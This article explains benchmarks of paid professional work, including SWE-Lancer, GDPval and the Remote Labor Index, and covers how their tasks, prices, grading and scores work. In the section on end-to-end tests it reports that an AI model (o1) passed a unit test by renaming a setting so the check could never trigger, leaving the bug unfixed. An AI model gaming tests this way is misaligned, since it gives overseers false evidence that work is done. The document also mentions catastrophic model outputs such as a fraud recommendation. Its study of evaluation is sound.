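# Benchmarks built from paid freelance projects and professional work tasks

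## What these benchmarks measure and the terms they use

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, used to compare AI models with each other or with people. Benchmarks of paid work take their tasks from jobs that people do for money, such as a freelancer drawing a floor plan or fixing a bug, a banker building a valuation model, or a nurse writing a care plan. An AI agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as files, code, a browser or a desktop. The agent receives the instructions and source files for the job, and graders then judge the work it produces.

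The field is new. OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs, in February 2025, and GDPval, with tasks from 44 occupations, that September. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 mostly freelance projects, in October. In 2026, the company Mercor released APEX-Agents, with tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and a group led by a team at the University of California, Berkeley released Agents' Last Exam, which spans 55 fields. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, ran a much smaller test in February 2026, giving agents three jobs that its own staff had done.

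The same model can score very differently on these benchmarks, so interpreting a score requires knowing what it counts. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval. The same model, at a lower reasoning setting, scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

### What paid work adds to exams and interface tests

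For years, the standard tests of language models resembled school exams. MMLU, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions across dozens of subjects. Each question has one right answer, and the model needs no files or software to give it. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes a move away from this format because exams and coding contests resemble little of most people's daily work. The move began with tests of bug fixing and machine-learning engineering, followed by SWE-Lancer and then GDPval.

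Other benchmarks test whether an agent can operate software. WebArena (2023) gives the agent working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, and OSWorld (2024) gives it a desktop with ordinary programs. The agent carries out a request by clicking and typing, and a script checks whether the result is correct. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare and finance work, describes such interactive suites as measures of goal completion, while its own tasks require work products such as appeal letters, credit memos and audit workpapers.

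Builders of the interface suites also tended to choose tasks that were convenient to collect. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) reports that some teams crowdsourced tasks around the interfaces they already had and others drew tasks from their own action histories, without considering how important or time-consuming each task was. The resulting tasks lean towards the concerns of academic computer scientists.

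*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an action from a workflow. It rejects a request to apply a color filter in a video editor, which is a single local edit, but accepts a request to move a running cheetah into footage of another race, where the tracking, cutting out, compositing and color matching have to fit together. Skill at short technical tasks does not fully carry over to these workflows. In the paper's June 2026 results, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and under 10% on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam.

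A workflow ends in a deliverable, the file or set of files that the worker hands over as finished work. A client can open it and accept it or send it back. For many of these tasks, a professional has already done the same job. Graders can compare the agent's version with that person's finished work, called the reference deliverable, so they don't have to define a good logo in the abstract.

The human version also brings a completion time and a price. In the Remote Labor Index the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, as Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, report. Most of the projects come from real transactions, so one can add up what an agent would have earned. GDPval had no invoices to draw on. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, instead estimated each task's value:

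task value = average estimated hours × median hourly wage in the occupation

Either way, the figure measures the cost of the labor, which only roughly indicates the value of the result. Brand and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average Remote Labor Index project, which paid about $600 for 29 hours of work. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns against equating pay or working hours with economic return.

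### One job from brief to grade

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a few Remote Labor Index projects and the agents' work on them in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. One is a jewelry design project. In the brief, or written description of the work, the client asks for a new version of their engagement ring with a marquise-cut center stone instead of the emerald-cut one, delivered as an updated 3D model and photorealistic renders in rose and yellow gold. The single input file contains a photo of the original ring and a table of its specifications.

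That is all the agent gets. The ring task is self-contained, meaning its instructions and files include everything needed to complete it without asking questions. In the original runs, agents were also instructed in the prompt not to ask any.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, time and a budget. For the July 2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety put Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender and FreeCAD. Each project could run for up to 24 hours, with a spending cap of $50, or $150 for Anthropic's more expensive Fable 5. A separate critic agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

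Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through the choice of scaffold, prompts and budget. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them, graders' preference for its work rose by 5 percentage points. A low score can therefore come from a weak setup as well as from a weak model.

Then people look at the ring. The standard procedure uses three evaluators, who open the agent's files next to the freelancer's and take the position of a reasonable client. Each gives one of three marks:

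1. The work falls short of the reference deliverable, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. The work satisfies the brief as well as the reference does, and the client would accept it.
3. The client would accept it, and its overall quality is higher than the reference's.

The automation rate is the share of projects whose majority rating is a 2 or a 3, meaning the AI's work is at least as good as the reference and acceptable to a reasonable client. Fable 5's ring was far better than what earlier models had produced, but a closer look showed that the prongs were rounded and low-effort, and the Center for AI Safety did not count it as acceptable finished work.

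GDPval's graders compare deliverables without being told who made them and say which they prefer. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the AI's work to the human's, and the win-or-tie rate also counts ties. GPT-5.2's 71% is a win-or-tie rate, made up of 50% wins and 21% ties.

An automation rate barely separates agents when all of them fail nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare agents' deliverables with one another, and fitted an Elo score, a rating of the kind chess players have. If two agents have ratings R₁ and R₂, the model gives these odds that graders prefer the work of the agent rated R₁:

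odds = 10^((R₁ − R₂)/400) to 1

On the Elo scale, a 400-point gap means 10-to-1 odds, or about a 91% chance, that the higher-rated work is preferred in a head-to-head comparison. A 100-point gap means about a 64% chance. The freelancers' own work is set at 1,000 points.

All of these numbers depend on human verdicts, so builders also report inter-rater agreement, which is how often two graders give the same verdict on the same work. It was 94.4% for the automation rate and 71% in GDPval. Graders agree easily when most deliverables are plainly broken, so the lower figure does not mean GDPval's graders were careless. Mazeika and colleagues expect the 94.4% figure to fall as agents' work gets more complex.

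### Three design choices

| Benchmark | Where the tasks come from | What the AI's work is compared with | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Past freelance software jobs | Automatic tests, for the coding jobs | Agent alone |
| GDPval | Tasks that professionals wrote from their own experience | A professional's deliverable | Agent alone |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly past freelance projects | The human professional's deliverable | Agent alone |
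| APEX-Agents | Tasks that professionals wrote for the test | A rubric | Agent alone |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' past projects, plus commissioned tasks | Reference files and rubrics, through coded checks | Agent alone |
| Epoch AI's test | Jobs its staff had done | A staff member's view of whether the result is usable | Agent alone, with human comments on one job |

The main advantage of using past jobs as benchmark tasks is that nobody wrote them with AI in mind. But benchmark builders still choose which jobs to include. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects, and they also left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team.

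Writing new tasks for a benchmark lets its builders control which kinds of work it covers. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and looked in each for the occupations with the largest total pay. It kept only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital, according to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Professionals then matched their requests to O*NET's task lists. Mazeika and colleagues also considered O*NET but preferred the job categories of the freelance marketplace Upwork, because some O*NET activities are as generic as retrieving information from electronic sources.

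When tasks are written for a benchmark, its builders also decide how hard they are. The tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026) take an experienced professional one to two hours, by the professionals' own estimates, and were refined over several rounds with a language model to make them harder. Brand and Burnham could not tell how much less like ordinary work this had made the tasks.

A rubric is a list of separate criteria, written in advance, that graders use to score a piece of work. It breaks one large judgment into small ones that a model can make, and APEX-Agents uses a model to make them. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics but dropped them because a design could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards. Comparing whole deliverables avoids this problem, but each comparison in GDPval took an expert more than an hour on average.

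Automatic tests cost the least to repeat, and they can check more than code. AutomationBench, one of the benchmarks *ShellBench* (2026) reviews, runs business workflows across 47 simulated apps and checks the state the agent leaves the apps in.

The grading method also affects which tasks a benchmark includes. Sun and colleagues want results that a program can check, so they reject "design an RPG game with monsters" but accept the exact reproduction of an existing game. The Remote Labor Index requires files that evaluators can open in a web viewer, and it leans heavily towards visual and audio work. These restrictions limit how far either score applies to work in general.

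These tests differ in whether the AI works alone. Scale AI says the Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI can "be the freelancer", rather than help with parts of a project. This keeps human help from affecting the result, but in many workplaces a person would look at a draft and ask for changes. One of Epoch AI's three jobs, writing an article, included two rounds of feedback and around forty comments. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) provides two kinds of human deliverable for 83 tasks, one by an expert alone and one by an expert using AI.

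### The drop-in remote worker

A "drop-in remote worker" is an AI that could take a computer-based job the way a new hire does. It would join the company, learn how things are done there, message colleagues, and work independently for weeks to finish large projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described it this way in June 2024 in the *From GPT-4 to AGI* section of *Situational Awareness*.

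Some researchers treat scores on paid work as a direct measure of progress towards such a worker. If remote work consists largely of projects, and a benchmark samples those projects fairly, then the share an agent completes estimates the share of remote work it could take over. The Center for AI Safety, for example, writes that the index's trend "directly captures" how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing. Mazeika and colleagues add that an AI that could do all current remote work, without having merely been fitted to the test, would probably have skills general enough to do new jobs as well. The electronic calculator, by contrast, replaced human calculators but could not do the work they retrained for.

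The argument depends on whether a job is a sum of separable projects. Brand and Burnham think it mostly isn't. They expect that even if models scored near-perfectly, professionals would delegate and check more work, much as programmers now do with coding agents. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites GDPval, where models matched experts within months while the economic effects stayed muted. Slow adoption could also explain this pattern, which weakens the evidence. The argument is most plausible for freelancing, where the whole job is often one project with a clear end, and much less plausible for salaried jobs, where briefs leave out much of what a worker knows.

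### Who builds the benchmarks

A test on which models look nearly as good as professionals helps OpenAI sell its models. But OpenAI's first GDPval results put a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, in first place, which is evidence against the company having crudely skewed the scores in its own favor. A company's interests can also influence a benchmark less obviously, through the choice of clearly specified tasks that suit current models. OpenAI lists its use of clearly specified tasks among GDPval's limitations.

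Scale AI and Mercor sell expert-made data and evaluation to AI developers, and a benchmark that the best models fail shows those developers what they might still want to buy. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, wants policymakers to prepare for automation. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, partners on the Remote Labor Index, have drawn rather different messages from it. When Scale AI announced the benchmark in 2025, it cited the 97.5% failure rate as evidence against fears of imminent, widespread automation. In a July 2026 post, when the top score had risen sixfold, the Center for AI Safety stressed how quickly it had risen.

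Epoch AI is also a non-profit and has no model to promote. Its test has a more unusual conflict of interest, because the person who held the job also judged whether AI could do it.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, joint research with Upwork from November 2026, reports larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. This may well be right, but both companies would like it to be true. Upwork makes its money from jobs on its freelance market, so it has reason to hope that AI will lead clients to commission more work.

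University teams want AI companies to use their tests. On the same day in July 2026, OpenAI cited Agents' Last Exam in a model launch and Meta cited JobBench, another benchmark of professional tasks. In a notice titled *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*, the University of California, Santa Barbara, called adoption by a leading lab "a strong form of validation".

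## SWE-Lancer and its freelance software jobs

SWE-Lancer was the first of these benchmarks to attach a price to every task and add up what an AI model would have earned. In *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a leading model could make $1 million from freelance software work. In February 2025, the best model would have earned about $403,000. A year later, OpenAI reported that a coding agent had passed 81% of the coding jobs in the benchmark's public part.

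### Where the jobs came from

All 1,488 tasks come from Expensify, which makes an app for managing expenses. The company keeps the app's code public on the code-sharing site GitHub and hires freelancers through Upwork to repair and extend it. The largest payout was $32,000, for a new feature. Miserendino and colleagues put the cheapest bug fixes at $50, while Expensify gives $250 as the bottom of the range. The million dollars averages about $670 per task.

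SWE-Lancer has two kinds of tasks. In a coding task, the agent receives an app's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to fix the bug or add the feature. In a management task, the agent reads the competing proposals that freelancers submitted for a job and picks one, as the hiring engineer did. OpenAI publicly released a subset called SWE-Lancer Diamond, which makes up about half of the benchmark by value.

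### One job from posting to payout

The Decoder describes one of the jobs, which paid $1,000 for fixing a bug that made users' profile pictures inconsistent from page to page. According to Expensify's *Welcome Contributors!*, such a job normally starts with a GitHub issue, with the price in its title, and a matching listing on Upwork. The title of GitHub's *Profile*, an issue about another profile-picture bug, includes a $1,000 price and a hold on payment until October 2, 2023.

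Once Expensify labels the issue "Help Wanted", freelancers compete for it. Each one reproduces the bug, traces it to particular files and lines, and posts a proposal explaining the cause and how to fix it. A reviewer chooses a proposal, and Expensify hires the person who wrote it and doesn't pay the others.

The winner then writes the code, tests it on phones and on the web, and submits it with screenshots from each platform. Two people review it, one of them an Expensify engineer, and they may ask for changes. After the fix reaches all users, Expensify waits at least seven days before paying. If the fix breaks something else, Expensify holds the payment until someone repairs the fault, and it has also cut the payment by 50% for each such fault.

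SWE-Lancer turns two parts of this process into tasks. In the management task, the agent chooses between proposals, and in the coding task, it fixes the bug so that the app works. An agent working on the profile-picture job doesn't have to win it with a proposal, and no reviewer reads its code. When the agent has finished, a script logs in to the app, uploads profile pictures and goes through steps that involve more than one account. The benchmark credits the agent with the full $1,000 if the app passes and nothing if it fails.

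### Why end-to-end tests are stricter

Many coding benchmarks rely on unit tests. A unit test calls one function with a known input and checks the output, so a model can sometimes pass it without solving the problem. A commenter on Hacker News pointed to a case in the appendix of the SWE-Lancer paper, taken from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of bug fixes in open-source projects. A piece of code raised an error whenever an object's "filterable" setting was false. OpenAI's o1 model put an underscore in front of the setting's name. The code then looked up a nonexistent setting and used the default value, "true", so the error could never appear.

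An end-to-end test operates the whole app as a user would. In Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government collection of AI tests, the software rebuilds the app, starts its server and runs a scripted session in a browser. If the test changes a profile picture, a mistake in the upload, the server or the display can make the job fail. Experienced engineers checked each test three times.

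Agents can use the benchmark's "user tool" to run nearly the same sequence while they work and see how the app behaves after a change. o1 did better with this tool, according to TechTalks' *Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperforms GPT-4o and o1 in software engineering* (2025).

Expensify's own standard is higher than passing the tests. Its reviewers can reject working code that nobody would want to maintain, and test scripts check only the steps their writers thought of. Inspect Evals excludes three of the coding tasks after finding problems with them.

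### Choosing between proposals

For a management task, the right answer is whichever proposal the original engineering manager chose. In The Decoder's example, a feature for inserting images on an iPhone, the agent had to weigh how each proposal handled different clipboard formats, how many permissions it would ask the user for, and how closely it followed normal iPhone behavior. TechTalks notes that several proposals can be technically correct. In those cases, the score partly measures agreement with one manager's preferences.

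Models did much better at choosing among proposals than at coding. GPT-4o chose correctly in 37% of the management tasks in Diamond but passed only 8% of the coding tasks. One reason is that judging a solution is easier than producing one. Guessing also helps, because a random pick from four proposals would be right a quarter of the time, whereas random edits to a large app would almost never fix the problem.

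Expensify took the gap as a hint that AI might join software teams as an adviser before it was useful as a coder. Later coding scores show that this prediction was wrong.

### From 26% to 81% in a year

The table gives the share of Diamond coding tasks that each model passed, with one attempt per task in the 2025 results.

| Published | Model | Reasoning effort | Coding tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
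| February 2025 | GPT-4o | Not a reasoning model | 8.0% |
| February 2025 | o1 | High | 16.5% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not a reasoning model | 26.2% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Extra high | 74.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Extra high | 76.0% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Extra high | 81.4% |

On the full benchmark in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned $403,000, o1 $380,000 and GPT-4o $304,000. Claude made the right choice in 44.9% of the Diamond management tasks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey, treats Claude's scores of 26.2% and 44.9% as equivalent to the $403,000, but those scores are from the Diamond tasks, on which Claude earned $208,050 out of $500,800.

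The 2025 models quickly found the right file, often faster than a person would. They failed mostly at fixing the bug, because its cause could span several parts of the app and they would patch only the place where it appeared.

o1's score rose from 16.5% to 48.5% when a task counted as solved if any of seven attempts passed. The benchmark has a test that can identify a working attempt, but a client without such a test would have to read seven patches, and perhaps none of them would work.

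The 2026 scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), which includes SWE-Lancer only in a table at the end, with no dollar figures or management tasks. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a score since. OpenAI's code for running the benchmark is still available in *Frontier Evals*.

OpenAI revised the benchmark between the two sets of results. In July 2025 it removed the need for an internet connection during runs, which had been a main cause of variation in scores. The number of tasks also changed, and Diamond now has 198 coding tasks and 265 management tasks. The old and new percentages are therefore not strictly comparable, although these changes seem unlikely to explain a rise of 55 points.

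### Leaked answers and simplified bugs

A bigger worry about the recent scores is that models may have seen the answers during training. Expensify's code and its freelancers' fixes are public. The SWE-Lancer paper compared tasks from before and after the models' training cutoffs and found no clear advantage on the older ones. That is reassuring about the models of early 2025, but it can't rule out an advantage for models trained after Diamond went online.

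OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because of the same problem. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), published less than three weeks after the 81.4% score, cites leakage into training data as well as flawed tests. SWE-Lancer also draws on public code, so some of that 81.4% could reflect memorization. Without a similar audit, it is unclear how much.

The benchmark's builders created each coding task by putting a bug back into a later version of the app. An anonymous Hacker News commenter who had looked through 20 to 30 of the tasks argued that many of these bugs were far simpler than the ones Expensify had paid freelancers to fix. In one case, freelancers had originally replaced a single postal-code rule with separate rules for each country, but the commenter said the benchmark's version of the bug was a small error in the rules for two countries. In another,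 about a chat room that wrongly appeared empty, the inserted code just returned an empty list, with a code comment marking this as intentional.

If that is right, the prices no longer match the work. The complaint is specific enough to check against the public files, but it is based on one person's sample. The early results also count slightly against it, since the best model of the time failed about three quarters of these supposedly trivial jobs. Vague descriptions or overly strict tests might explain some of those failures.

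Newer software benchmarks try to avoid both problems. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had working engineers write 100 new change requests for 87 open-source projects, and kept 76 of them private. The typical request is 148 words long, while the typical reference solution changes 471 lines of code. The tasks were picked to be hard for current models. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score in November 2026, at 67.3%, but the grading gives partial credit, so this doesn't mean that it finished two thirds of the tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* scores the quality of the code change and does not assign it a dollar value.

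### What a payout says about difficulty

SWE-Lancer's dollar score is a weighted count of passed tasks:

dollars earned = sum of the prices of all tasks passed

Weighting tasks by price has some appeal because a plain percentage counts a one-line fix the same as a video player for four platforms, and a price at least comes from a buyer who had to spend real money. But it also gives a few jobs a lot of weight. The $32,000 feature alone makes up 3.2% of the total, as much as 48 average tasks.

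A job's price seems to have been a weak guide to how hard Claude 3.5 Sonnet found it. The model passed 26.2% of the Diamond coding tasks and earned $58,000 of the $236,000 available, or 24.5%. The jobs it passed were therefore only about 8% cheaper, on average, than the jobs it failed. The gap would be much larger if price tracked difficulty closely. However, this is one model on one subset, and a few large jobs could shift the result.

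On the management tasks, by contrast, Claude picked the right proposal 44.9% of the time but earned about 57% of the money. Subtracting its coding earnings from its Diamond total leaves about $150,000, out of roughly $265,000 available for management. *Can LLMs earn $1M from real freelance coding work?*, from the software company DX's newsletter, reports that Claude solved 33.7% of all tasks but earned about 40% of the total, probably because of these management earnings.

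Nearly three quarters of Claude's Diamond earnings came from choosing between other people's plans. The benchmark credits the model with a task's full price for a correct choice, but at Expensify, a freelancer whose proposal wins is paid only after writing the code and getting it through review.

Prices also reflect things other than technical difficulty. A job may pay well because it is urgent, or because testing it on every device is tedious. Expensify's rates have to attract people who know they may write several losing proposals for each one that wins. For a time, the company also paid a 50% bonus for fixes it merged within three business days and deducted 50% when the work reached nine days. One freelancer could therefore have earned three times as much as another for an equally good fix to the same bug.

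### Why the dollars are not income

Nobody paid Claude $403,000. Freelancers had finished these jobs, and Expensify had paid them, before any model attempted the work. An agent looking for new jobs would face a different calculation:

expected income per job = chance of being hired × chance the client accepts the work × price − cost of the attempt

SWE-Lancer assumes that the agent gets every job and that attempts cost nothing. At Claude's 26.2% pass rate, a $1,000 job is then worth $262 on average. If the agent won only one job in five, that would fall to about $52, before computing costs. Expensify also limits new contributors to one job at a time.

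One Hacker News commenter pointed out that a freelancer who gets only a quarter of jobs right would soon collect bad reviews and stop finding work. Another replied that clients adapt to whatever is cheapest, and would take more care with their instructions if an agent cost a fraction of a freelancer's fee. The higher pass rates of 2026 make that reply more convincing than it was at the time.

But cheap, capable agents would also change the prices. Expensify offered $1,000 for the profile-picture bug when it needed a person to fix it. If an agent could do the same work for a few dollars, Expensify could run the agent itself and save the difference. The Remote Labor Index also reports dollars earned, but adds a measure called autoflation, which tracks how far AI lowers the cost of completing a fixed set of projects.

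## GDPval and its tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations

OpenAI released GDPval seven months after SWE-Lancer, which tests one kind of work at one company. For GDPval, OpenAI hired professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, concierges and film editors, to write tasks based on their own jobs. The name comes from gross domestic product. People from the same occupation grade the work, because something like a nursing care plan can't be graded with a script.

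In September 2025, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI's newest figure, from April 2026, is 84.9%.

### Choosing the occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. The largest was real estate, at 13.8%, and the smallest was information, which includes the news and film industries, at 5.4%. Together, the nine sectors make up about three quarters of the economy.

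GDPval then assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation. Some results look odd. For example, private detectives and general managers count as retail trade, and customer service representatives count as finance.

Within each sector, OpenAI then took the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages (the number of workers multiplied by their average pay). This favors large occupations over well-paid ones. Registered nurses rank first in health care, at $323 billion a year, and the list includes medical secretaries but not physicians.

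To apply the rule that at least 60% of an occupation's tasks must be digital, OpenAI had GPT-4o label each task in O*NET as digital or physical. A task's weight depends on how often workers do it, how important it is and how relevant it is to the occupation. The weights add up to 100%, so the calculation is simple:

digital share = sum of the weights of all tasks labeled digital

The digital share is 100% for lawyers and editors, but counter and rental clerks only just qualified, at 63.9%. GPT-4o labeled answering the telephone and explaining rental fees as digital, but greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as physical. Each of the clerks' digital tasks has a weight of at least 5.7%, so changing the label on any one of them would have excluded the occupation. Changing a few disputed labels would still have left most of the list intact, because only rental clerks and recreation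 workers have a share below 70%.

Retail trade has only four occupations on the list, apparently because no fifth one qualified, so the total is 44 instead of 45.

Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total, but the benchmark does not weight occupations by earnings. Each occupation has five tasks in the public set, so concierges, who earn $1.8 billion in total, affect the score as much as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion. Despite the name, a GDPval score doesn't estimate what share of GDP an AI could produce.

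### Writing and reviewing the tasks

OpenAI accepted about one in ten of the people who applied to write tasks for GDPval. Applicants needed at least four years of full-time experience in their occupation and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Those hired had an average of 14 years of experience, and most lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham wrote that they did not know how OpenAI had paid the task writers, and that poorly paid writers might not bother to make tasks realistic. In the version of their paper published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues added that pay varied by occupation and experience, with a minimum of $40 an hour. That minimum seems enough to get careful work from a rental clerk, but it would be low for a law firm partner, if anyone at that level received it.

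Each writer produced a request and a finished deliverable, and about two thirds of the tasks include at least one reference file. Writers based the tasks on work they had done, but OpenAI told them to leave out personal and confidential information. When reviewers spotted such details, the writers replaced them with realistic fictional ones.

Every writer first completed a practice task and revised it until a reviewer approved it. On later tasks, OpenAI's models flagged possible problems, such as missing files or a task that seemed to take only five minutes, but writers could ignore these suggestions. A generalist then checked that the task met the project's requirements, and someone from the occupation judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the information given. Another expert worked with the writer on revisions. Each task went through at least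 three human reviews, and the average was five.

The reviews made the tasks clear. Professionals rated 89% of them as well specified and only 8% as underspecified. Clear tasks are also easier for models. GPT-5, for example, did worse when OpenAI shortened its prompts.

The full set has 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in total. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the 2025 scores come from this public set. Patwardhan and colleagues write that GDPval covers the majority of O*NET work activities, and the public set includes 26 of the 41. These activities are very broad categories, however, and the public set covers 208, or 14%, of O*NET's 1,470 more specific tasks.

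### A price quote for medical equipment

One of the public tasks, as Brand and Burnham summarize it, is for an account manager at a company that makes medical equipment. The agent receives an Excel sheet with pricing information and a prospective client's request for a quote, and it has to produce the quote as an Excel file.

The quote must also meet certain World Health Organization standards. These aren't among the files, so the agent has to find them on the web. It then has to work out what they require, take the right prices from the sheet and arrange the quote so that the client can follow it.

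The professional who wrote the task also prepared a quote, which serves as the reference deliverable. Experts wrote rubrics to make grading more consistent, but the score depends on which deliverable graders prefer as a whole. Two quotes could have the same correct total but differ in how well they explain what the client would be buying.

Other tasks require less calculation and more writing. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two field investigators' reports and some images into a PDF report on an insurance claim. In another, the only deliverable is the text of an email in which a service representative at a government agency answers a question about the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement savings plan for US federal employees.

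Patwardhan and colleagues give two different averages for how long a task in the public set takes a professional. Their analysis of speed and cost gives 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, while a table of task statistics gives 9.49 hours, which is 41% higher. They don't explain the difference. Professionals estimated the times, so the two averages may come from different sets of estimates.

People usually cite seven hours for GDPval, which matches the lower average. The median of five hours is probably a better guide to a typical task, because a few very long tasks (up to 100 hours) raise the average.

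### The blind comparison

Professionals in the task's occupation grade the work. For the medical quote, a sales professional would read the client's request, open the price sheet and compare the quotes without being told which is the AI's. The grader rates the AI's version as better than, as good as or worse than the human's, and writes down the reasons.

For the 2025 results, OpenAI had each model do every public task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison takes more than an hour, so grading one model would take about a year of full-time work and cost at least $79,000 at the minimum rate of $40 an hour.

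Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI hasn't said how many graders judged its later models, and that little is known about what graders are told. A grader who imagines being the client may care most about whether the prices are right, while another may be swayed by an attractive layout.

The comparison is also not fully blind. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style or content. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognized an AI's work might mark it down out of dislike or mark it up for being impressive. The size and direction of any bias are unknown. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report asking graders to guess which deliverable came from an AI, which would have shown how often they could tell.

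The models also worked in different setups. OpenAI ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps, partly because Claude's app had a new feature for creating files. OpenAI gave its own models web search, a tool for running code and preinstalled software libraries. It chose these setups to get good work out of every model, but as a result the scores compare whole products as much as the models inside them.

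### The 2025 results

Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% wins or ties, while GPT-5 had 38.8%. OpenAI's models had improved quickly from GPT-4o, which was released in spring 2024 and had about 12.5%.

Claude was especially good at formatting documents and laying out slides. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), its win rate was 48% on PowerPoint files, 46% on PDFs and 45% on Excel files, but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 had 22%. Perhaps graders gave a lot of credit for appearance, which matters little in an email. But the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so they may have been harder for the models.

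The strongest models came close to matching the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but in some other sectors every model had a low win rate.

The October 2025 and ICLR versions of the paper both report the same headline result, that Claude matched or beat the experts in 47.6% of the tasks. The earlier version mistakenly described this as "just over half", which the ICLR version corrects to "just under half".

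The explanation of GPT-5's results also changed. In October, Patwardhan and colleagues said accuracy was the model's main strength and formatting errors were the main reason it lost. In the final version, the model's main strength is following instructions, and formatting no longer stands out as its main weakness. Both explanations come from automated sorting of the graders' written comments, so finer distinctions between the models' weaknesses may be unreliable.

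### Why the models lost

The table groups the errors in the ICLR version into three kinds. The percentages are shares of all the work each model submitted, whether it won or lost.

| Type of error | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out something required or used the wrong format | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
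| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver promised files or use the data they were given. In the medical equipment task, a model might describe a quote in the chat without producing the spreadsheet.

Factual errors look rare, but the table includes only errors that graders noticed and wrote down. A grader who spends an hour or two reviewing a day's worth of work could easily miss a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, but is much less likely to overlook a missing file.

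These errors also explain only a minority of the losses. They add up to about 15% of Claude's work, yet Claude lost 52% of its comparisons. For GPT-5 the figures are 18% and 61%. In most of the other losses, graders may have thought the professional did a better job.

The severity ratings support this interpretation. OpenAI asked another group of experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. In nearly half of the ratings, the experts found the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. In another 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version.

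About 29% of the ratings were worse than that. These included roughly 3% that were catastrophic, meaning that using the work could do serious harm, for instance through a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. The rest of the 29% were for work judged unfit for use but not dangerous.

Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of the time, these ratings imply that roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unusable or worse, and a little under 2% were catastrophic. The win rate doesn't reflect how severe a failure is, because a dangerous diagnosis and a slightly thin report both count as losses. Nobody rated the professionals' deliverables on the same scale, so it's unclear how much more often GPT-5 failed badly than they did.

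Some of GPT-5's faults were easy to fix. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. OpenAI wrote a prompt telling the model to convert every page or slide into an image, look at it, and correct anything cut off or overlapping. The prompt also banned an unusual hyphen character that some computers display badly.

The prompt raised the share of runs in which GPT-5 looked at its own work from 15% to 97%. It eliminated the black squares and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors to 64%. Graders preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often with this prompt. Letting the model reason for longer helped about as much, with a gain of up to 6.1 points between settings.

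### From 48% to 85% in seven months

The table shows the main scores that OpenAI has published. All of them count ties.

| Published | Model | Wins or ties | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% | High |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Run in Claude's app |
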